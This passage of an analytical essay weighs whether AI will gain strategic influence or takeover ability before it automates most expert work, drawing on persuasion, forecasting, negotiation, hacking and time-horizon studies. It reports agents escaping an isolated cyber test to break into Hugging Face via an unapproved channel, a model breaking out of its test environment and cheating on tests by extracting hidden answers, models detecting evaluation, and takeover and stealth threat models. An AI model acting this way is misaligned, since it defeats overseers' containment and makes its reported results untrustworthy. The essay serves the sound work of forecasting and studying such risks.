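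His reply is more convincing for expert work than for a takeover attempt, which people might stop after a single exposed failure. If an attempt has 50 steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that the whole attempt stays hidden is about 8 per cent. A programming agent that made mistakes at the same rate would have two or three errors to fix and could still deliver a good program.

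ChaosGPT, an agent that its user told to destroy humanity, posted some tweets before it was shut down. One of the debaters attributed its failure to poor strategic judgement and an inability to recover from frequent mistakes. It had also started under constant observation and without human allies. An AI adviser that officials already trust has more room for error. It may lose some credibility after a bad forecast, but it can give better advice the following week. The danger of exposure is therefore a much smaller obstacle to low levels of influence than to takeover.

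Developers also have a commercial reason to train systems for ordinary work. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate* reports that Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, builds simulated workplaces in which agents learn to do computer work, starting with software development. Nobody openly sells comparable training for taking over the world, but armies, lobbyists and political campaigns pay for many of the skills that would be useful in a takeover.

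### Whether the fork argument works

Kokotajlo also makes a "fork argument" against using economic growth to forecast the point of no return. If the strategically relevant AI skills arrive together, a fast takeoff becomes more likely, and growth speeds up too late to be a useful measure. If they do not, growth is still a poor guide, because the skills that speed it up could arrive before or after the ones that cause the point of no return.

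The same argument would apply to expert work. If the abilities needed for expert work and for strategic influence are closely related, AI systems gain them together, so the automation of expert work gives no advance warning of influence. If the abilities are not closely related, progress in one does not predict progress in the other. Both conclusions require further assumptions.

Closely related abilities can arrive years apart if one requires more of the same skill. Suppose both thresholds depend on a single general ability, and automating over half of expert work requires a score of 60 while takeover requires 80. If the best system's score rises by 10 points a year, it reaches the automation threshold two years before the takeover threshold. Automation would still predict takeover ability very well, because both depend on the same score. If the score rises by 40 points a year, the gap shrinks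 to six months. So related abilities arrive almost together only if progress is fast or the required levels are close. Kokotajlo's fast-takeoff scenario assumes rapid progress.

Even unrelated abilities can arrive in a predictable order. Translation and plumbing require largely different skills, but a forecaster who studied both could reasonably have expected cheap machine translation before robot plumbers. Similarly, someone who studied expert work and strategy separately could find good reasons to expect one first, though progress in one might still be little help in predicting exactly when the other will arrive.

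The fork argument therefore leaves open which threshold comes first and whether anyone can predict the order. A forecaster can't assume that automation will come first and give useful warning without evidence about how closely the abilities are related and how much ability each threshold requires.

### The dispute over transfer

How closely the abilities are related depends largely on transfer, which means applying what a system learned on one kind of task to a very different kind. People are unusually good at it. Human brains evolved for tasks like hunting antelope on the savannah, and people now use them to run companies. The participants in *AI Timelines* described this as transfer from "savannah to boardroom" and disagreed about how much AI could achieve without it.

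One participant proposed a test in which developers would train a system to learn new video games, using only platform games, visual novels and point-and-click adventures, and then give it a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen. Erdil said that if the system became decent at the game after the equivalent of an hour's play, he would probably move substantially towards the others' shorter forecasts.

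In 2023, Erdil expected weak transfer between tasks to hold back the automation of remote work. He thought the systems of the early 2030s would be very good at some things, but would fail bizarrely at others and lack competence in whole areas. An AI working as an engineer might lose track of a long chain of reasoning, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. Developers would have to remove such weaknesses gradually, so AI could be valuable throughout the economy without being able to take over most people's jobs.

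Cotra also leaned against expecting human-like transfer within the next decade, but thought AI could transform AI research without it. She compared the systems she expected to grizzly bears, which are born with instincts for catching salmon. An AI engineer would similarly have instincts for coding from its training, but would be slow to learn to hunt antelope if given a body. It could partly compensate by drawing on the vast human knowledge in its training data and by writing down lessons. Cotra expected such systems to have awkward gaps, which might require larger models or more engineering time to fill.

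Neither of them worked out in detail what this implied for strategic skill, so what follows is partly inference. If Erdil is right, skill at coding would not make a system a good strategist. Developers would have to train strategic skill separately, with slow feedback and few suitable examples, so takeover ability might come no earlier than broad automation. Erdil supported this reading when he was asked what would happen if an AI company in 2030 deliberately built a misaligned, power-seeking system and secretly put it in charge. He said that nothing notable would happen, because the system would not be capable enough to manage the company.

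But weak transfer could also bring influence first. If a military organisation trained a system specifically for hacking or propaganda, it could be useful without learning accountancy or bridge design. Broad automation would still require developers to train AI for many other professions. The order would then depend on which specialised systems developers chose to build.

If Cotra is right, the first systems that excel at AI research might have little skill at strategy. In 2023 she gave this as one reason she thought the risk was lower than people around MIRI did. But in Planned Obsolescence she expects automated AI research to produce systems that learn new skills from far less data. Such systems could learn law, management and military planning without extensive separate training in each. AI would then probably become able to do most expert work and to take over at around the same time,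 after a period in which it was superb at coding and much weaker at both.

Progress since 2023 fits the expectation that AI abilities would be uneven. In a later comment on the debate, Cotra wrote that AI had advanced almost twice as fast as she expected on computer tasks lasting a few hours. But she had overestimated how useful it would be to people who did not program, because she expected an assistant that could reliably book flights and restaurants. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence noted that agents surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks but still lagged behind people in learning on the job and flexible long-term memory.

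A solicitor needs memory and the ability to learn on the job to serve a client over many years, and a political adviser needs them to keep track of alliances. Improving these abilities would therefore bring both thresholds closer. It would probably make a larger difference to strategic influence, because much expert work consists of separate documents and calculations, while nearly every strategy depends on remembering what other people did and learning from it.

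### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

After the 2023 debate, Erdil shortened his median forecast from 40 years to 30. In 2025, he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30 per cent chance of this happening within ten.

He starts from what people earn for work they can do from home, which is about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The US accounts for about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide, which he reduces to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asks when revenue from AI might reach that level, using chip maker NVIDIA's sales as his measure.

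Erdil noted that since early 2023 NVIDIA's revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion annualised each quarter. At that rate, it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, whereas continued exponential growth would take seven or eight years. He considers the linear forecast too pessimistic and prefers one in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. As a precedent, he cites internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

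NVIDIA's sales are an imperfect measure of automation because, as a commenter on Erdil's article objected, they measure how much companies spend on AI, which may differ greatly from how much work it does. Erdil's earlier forecasts also proved too slow in some respects. In 2023, his median scenario had individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten years. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* calculated from OpenAI's revenue in 2024 that the company would reach that figure in 2026 if its growth continued. Erdil agreed that events had generally moved faster than he expected, but said progress in coherence over long tasks had stayed roughly on trend.

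Erdil also bases his case on computing power. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaces, and he uses an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for one brain. He calculates that if prices continue to fall, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres 20 years from now could provide 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second, about ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

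That 2024 total was equivalent to about four million brains, far too few to replace the world's experts but enough for thousands of AI advisers, even if each needed a hundred times as much computing power as a person. So if Erdil is right about computing power, the shortage delays automation much more than it delays influence. His view of transfer is a reason to doubt that influence comes first, because AI advisers without strategic skill would have little effect however many there were. Someone who accepts his argument about computing power but thinks strategic skill will be fairly easy for AI to acquire should expect influence first.

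He also doubts that AI could greatly speed up its own development through better software alone. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the supply of computing power no more than doubled. He expects large feedback effects mainly after AI has automated much of the economy. If strategic skill depends on those effects, AI would gain it after it could automate most expert work.

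### Strategic work is also expert work

Political advice, law, diplomacy and military planning are expert work. An AI that replaced every senior political adviser would automate only a very small share of expert work, but it might influence nearly every government.

The overlap also makes it likely that AI will have some useful strategic skills by the time it can do half of expert work. Suppose a takeover requires five kinds of expert work, and AI can do half of all kinds, picked at random. The chance that it can do at least one of the five is 31 in 32, but the chance that it can do all five is only 1 in 32. Real skills are related, so the chance of having all five would be higher. Even so, the example shows why AI could be influential at the halfway point and still lack some of the skills a takeover requires. Davidson likewise expects AI to be able to perform well over half of cognitive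 tasks before it can disempower humanity.

Developers that train models to negotiate contracts, draft legislation and advise company boards also train some strategic skills, because clients pay for them. This weakens the argument that commercial training will lead AI to automate expert work before it gains strategic influence. A model can do expert work once it is as good as an ordinary professional. Takeover requires more ability, because an AI that only matches human strategists would still face opponents who have good strategists, and perhaps AI, of their own.

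## Testing AI systems for strategic abilities

Researchers have tested AI systems for persuasion, forecasting, negotiation and hacking, usually one ability at a time and over hours or days. The best systems now beat human experts at text-based persuasion and roughly match them at short-range forecasting. But most of these tests leave out the difficulties that real opponents would create.

### Persuasion

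*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

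The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later coached 43 of them with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

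The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

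AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

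An audience with time and staff would probably be harder to overwhelm. A finance ministry that receives 37 claims from an AI adviser can ask its economists to check them, but a participant in an online survey has to judge them alone in a few minutes.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

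Most of the effect on opinions later wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. A median of ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

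If a campaign got 5 per cent of a country's adults to hold one such conversation, with the same results, average opinion across the country would have moved by about 0.1 points ten months later. That could matter in a very close vote, but it would not give an AI system lasting control over a government. Repeated conversations might preserve or increase the effect, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

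An AI system could also gain influence by persuading a few officials it advises every day. The experiments provide less evidence about this, because the persuaders and their audience were strangers and little depended on the outcome. Officials might come to trust a familiar adviser more than they would a stranger, or they might learn when to doubt it.

Rivals may also have equally good AI. If two parties use the same model to argue opposite sides, neither gains much from its skill. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for. A misaligned model could gain power in a similar way by arguing slightly better for the side it preferred, if neither party noticed.

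### Forecasting

A strategist has to predict events, and AI systems have become good at predicting them a few months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and how much a barrel of Brent crude would cost. Those whose predictions were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points.

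Anyone can enter the Cup, so its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also makes a stricter comparison. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the AI systems, which could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten AI systems that had done best on other questions. The AI team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. It had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025.

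*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference between the professionals and the AI systems had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer. Neither of the 2026 differences was statistically significant, so the professionals may not have been better than the AI systems. Individually, the professionals still had an advantage, as four of the ten beat every AI system in summer, down from nine in spring.

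A third comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

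Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute has been comparing new AI systems with superforecasters' predictions it last collected in 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. Since the two comparisons largely agree, it is reasonable to conclude that AI systems roughly match these forecasters on questions of this kind.

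Strategy also depends on answering conditional questions. A government considering sanctions, for example, needs to know what will happen if it imposes them and what will happen if it does not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year before the essay and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the essay thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and expected it to improve gradually.

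These forecasting tests also leave out opponents who adapt to a strategist's moves. The Cup's questions cover only about four months, whereas many strategic decisions take years to play out.

Good forecasts can earn money, which an AI system could use to gain influence. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so most traders with similar tools should expect far less. The forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent since June on an initial $100,000.

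The cost of these systems is evidence against Kokotajlo's suggestion that capable AI advisers will at first be too expensive for ordinary firms. The developer of the AI that won the Metaculus Cup spent a couple of thousand dollars and less than 150 hours on it. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars for a forecast, while one from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At least in forecasting, AI was already cheap enough for ordinary businesses when it became as good as experts.

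Customers have started to use these forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the company Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. AI forecasts have much less influence when ministers only read them than when ministers always follow them.

### Negotiation and long-run planning

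Much of the research on AI negotiation uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players talk privately before each round and then move at the same time. They can make any promise and break it, so a player has to win allies and decide when to abandon them.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any large language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversations. General-purpose models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other without special training for the game. Anton Bakhtin, Noam Brown and colleagues had earlier reached human-level play by combining language models with strategic reasoning. *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark of bluffing and bargaining, cites their work.

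A model can betray an ally at the wrong moment. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) therefore uses a language model to sort players' messages by tactic and examines which tactics correlate with success. It also describes a 2024 evaluation of 35 negotiation tasks in which GPT-4 performed strongly but struggled with subjective judgment and adapting its strategy. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that result is weak evidence about current systems.

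Games between AI systems have one advantage over the persuasion experiments: every player faces rivals of similar ability. But one model can win only if others lose, so the average result would stay the same even if every model became twice as good at negotiating. To show that AI is approaching the ability to influence governments, researchers would need to have the models play many games against skilled people.

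Even beating expert players at Diplomacy would leave much of real political skill untested. The game has fixed rules, a known map and a clear winner, and it can be over in a day. In politics, a party leader who breaks a promise may need the same ally's votes five years later, and rivals can change the law, leak a private conversation or bring in someone outside the original bargain.

### Breaking into computer systems

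Hacking is easier to test realistically. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

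Progress was fast even between versions of the same model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed the institute's second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

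These results are better evidence of planning than success on separate puzzles would be, because the model has to remember what it has found and use it many steps later. However, the networks were easy targets. The AI Security Institute gave the models access at the start, no defenders tried to stop them, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

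OpenAI has tested a later model on harder targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities. It was the first model to do so. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
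- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers to the public test might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on that test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

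The published evidence mainly supports the first condition. OpenAI had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as success against "many" critical systems, and it was judging its own model. Still, the company had a commercial reason to decide that it did not, since its decision delayed a product and restricted its use.

None of these tests measures whether AI can stay hidden for months. If defenders have a 2 per cent chance each day of discovering an intruder, the intruder's chance of staying hidden for 180 days is under 3 per cent. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, it is about 84 per cent. A model that breaks in easily might therefore have almost no chance of lasting control, or a very good one, depending on a skill that the tests leave out.

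### Unauthorised access in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were supposed to be taking a cyber test in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

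The incident is evidence of a strategic ability that the tests above barely examine. Hundreds of agents worked together against a real organisation, doing something their developer had not asked for. But their purpose was narrow, and nothing in METR's account suggests a plan to control the company.

Unauthorised access differs from lasting influence because the victim can usually end it. An organisation that finds an intruder can change its passwords, rebuild its machines and call the police. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. An intruder has influence only if the intrusion changes the victim's decisions or the intruder keeps control of something the victim needs.

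The incident left later agents with less freedom. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites it as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and isolated its training systems more strictly.

An agent could gain influence through access that nobody noticed. If it secretly altered the figures a central bank uses to set interest rates, it would influence the bank's decisions for as long as the bank trusted those figures. The agent would need to know which figures mattered, predict how the bank would respond and avoid suspicion. These tasks require skill in forecasting and long-term planning more than in hacking.

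After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would try to break into the surrounding systems when a task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is an encouraging sign about Astra's behaviour, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues have warned that models tend to recognise when they are being tested. The result is also not evidence against Astra's ability, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

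### Company thresholds

AI developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability. OpenAI's framework rates a model's cyber ability as "High", a level below "Critical", if the model can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws or give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. The company first treated a released model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical, and less than four weeks later it confirmed that Astra was.

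The leading developers differ in how they treat persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the abilities its framework tracks, leaving it mainly to rules about how people may use its products. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tracks cyber ability too, and in September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research. It committed the company to studying cyber ability further but set no threshold for persuasion.

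The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ between companies. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company reviews the case for a model's safety before releasing it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required better protection against theft and misuse of the model. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The safeguards during development matter for strategic influence because a model can affect its developer's decisions before any customer uses it.

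These policies could miss an AI system that gained influence mainly through advice. In 2025, none of the three policies had a threshold for forecasting or negotiation, and only Google DeepMind's had one for manipulation. A model could become the most trusted adviser in several governments without reaching any cyber threshold. A government that relied on companies' announcements for warning would learn about a model with dangerous hacking abilities much sooner than about one that was dangerous because of its influence as an adviser.

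OpenAI decided to release Astra even though it had reached the Critical level. The company first delayed parts of the model's development and release, then judged that its safeguards were good enough. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and give other customers a version that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

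The safeguards may also slow the automation of expert work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a person may be able to review the action and let the work continue, but when a business connects its own software to the model, the task stops. An accounting firm running an agent overnight would have to plan for such interruptions. A model's strategic abilities can therefore delay its use for ordinary professional work, even when it can already do that work well enough.

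## Measuring how much expert work AI can do and how much it does

AI systems now match professionals on many office tasks when someone gives them the right files and clear instructions. They do much worse when they have to run a whole project, and most firms have so far given AI little of their work.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit, measures AI ability by the length of task an agent can complete. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is estimated. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.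 The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers a better guide to how much work a firm can hand over without review. It is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Suppose an agent has even odds of completing a ten-hour task, and its odds double each time the task's length halves. Its odds are 2 to 1 at five hours and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, at two and a half hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the agent would reach 99 per cent only at about six minutes. A pharmacist or an auditor might care most about the 99 per cent horizon, but METR does not report it because measuring it would take many more short tasks.

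Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for ten hours. The agent's chance of success also varies between ten-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

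The method worked well until models began to fail too few of the tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and that METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

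METR is also less sure how long people need for the longest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts, but only 4 every time. METR put the model's 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

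Cheating makes the newest estimates less reliable. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The confidence interval for the middle figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest is probably the best guide to expert work, because an employer gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests.

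Even a precise horizon for software would be a poor guide to other professions. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. The people it times have little background knowledge of the task, like a new employee or a freelancer. Other fields also have very different horizons. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI must read a screen and click on things. A five-hour horizon for software would then correspond to three to eight minutes of this kind of work.

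Horizons can also understate what AI can do on very large projects. Cotra points out that people rarely do a year's work as a single task. They plan it, divide it among a team and fit the parts together. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage a much larger project by assigning pieces of it to others. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

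### Tests of office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Arora, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. A panel compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9 per cent of these comparisons.

The newest GDPval scores compare models only with one another. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version, scored on the Elo scale used in chess. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, on a scale that gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600. By the Elo formula, Opus should produce the better work in about 82 per cent of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. The scores don't show how often either model would beat a professional, because no professional has been rated.

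A stronger model can also score lower on this test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version, although Astra scored 69 per cent to Sol's 60 on a test of business workflows. Astra took 24 turns for each GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have lost points because it stopped sooner.

The Remote Labor Index uses longer projects. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built it from 240 projects, such as animations, architectural plans and games, that freelancers had already completed in almost 29 hours on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept AI's version in place of the freelancer's. When the researchers published the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. That score is too old to be a good guide to today's agents. But GPT-5.2 did as well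 as professionals on most GDPval tasks only two months later, so the choice of test makes a large difference.

### Judgments by people who do the job

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to judge AI's performance at tasks from their own occupations. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. They wrote two realistic examples of each task. Five models from a pool of more than 40 attempted each example, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits.

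The preliminary results include more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The average across all the models ranged from 47 per cent in legal work to 73 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text.

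AI's success rate also depends on the quality required. The researchers' fitted curves imply that, for tasks that take an hour, 63 per cent of AI answers are at least minimally sufficient, 52 per cent are at least of average quality, and just over a quarter are superior. A firm that needs only passable first drafts could therefore use AI for more than twice as many of these tasks as a firm that needs superior work.

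Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times longer cut AI's success rate only from 60 to about 52 per cent, a much smaller drop than METR found for software. One explanation they offer is that some tasks have more steps that depend on one another. A program built on a faulty database may be useless, but a long report with one weak chapter may still be good enough.

Because the share of acceptable answers falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement makes the time horizon much longer. If the share drops by about eight percentage points when tasks become ten times longer, an eight-point improvement makes the 50 per cent horizon about ten times longer. By one of the study's estimates, the horizon grew from three or four hours to a week in little more than a year. Most of that growth could come from a modest rise in the share of acceptable answers, so it may not mean a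 large change in office work.

If recent progress continues, the researchers expect success rates of 80 to 95 per cent at the minimally sufficient level on most of these tasks by 2029. They treat this as a fast scenario and expect near-perfect results to take several more years.

### An attempt to automate real jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real job. One of its researchers chose three tasks that staff had already done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each, and estimated when AI would have an even chance of success.

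| Task | Result | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data | After about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
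| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site, then invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The copying usually takes the researcher about two hours and is mostly tedious. The task was as hard for AI as work that takes a skilled programmer several days. At one point, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

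The experiment was small and involved little engineering time, and models have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The copying may therefore succeed earlier than the researcher expected, although a model can score well with partial credit and still make the kind of mistake that ruined the footnotes.

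### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because testers do different amounts of the job for the AI. In one GDPval task, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The instructions list every musician's microphones, speakers and instruments. A working technician would have to get this information from five people, and one of them might change his setup the night before the show.

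The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* describes a test called APEX. In early 2026, the best models completed 78 per cent of legal tasks and about 65 per cent of tasks in medicine, consulting and finance when the tasks came as fixed lists of steps. When agents had to move between applications and complicated files by themselves, they succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent after several tries. They failed most often because they lost track of the goal while changing files.

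The scoring rule also affects how capable a model appears. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met every requirement in 31 per cent of attempts. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 89 per cent of the time would get the same score. Testers could describe such a model as 89 per cent accurate or as failing more than two-thirds of its assignments.

A success rate also does not measure the share of tasks a firm can automate. A 65 per cent success rate could mean that AI reliably does 65 per cent of tasks, which the firm can then hand over, or that it fails unpredictably on about a third of attempts at every task, in which case someone has to check everything. So Mertens and colleagues' results do not establish that AI had passed the "over half" threshold for expert work by late 2025, even for tasks done entirely in text.

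### From a capable model to a replacement

Suppose an insurer has 40 people who handle 1,000 claims a day, and a new model can assess a claim as well as they can. The insurer first needs permission to give the model customers' medical and financial records, which takes four months. The Argument notes that a better model does little to speed up legal steps like this. Engineers then spend three months connecting the model to the claims database, the payment system and the customers' letters.

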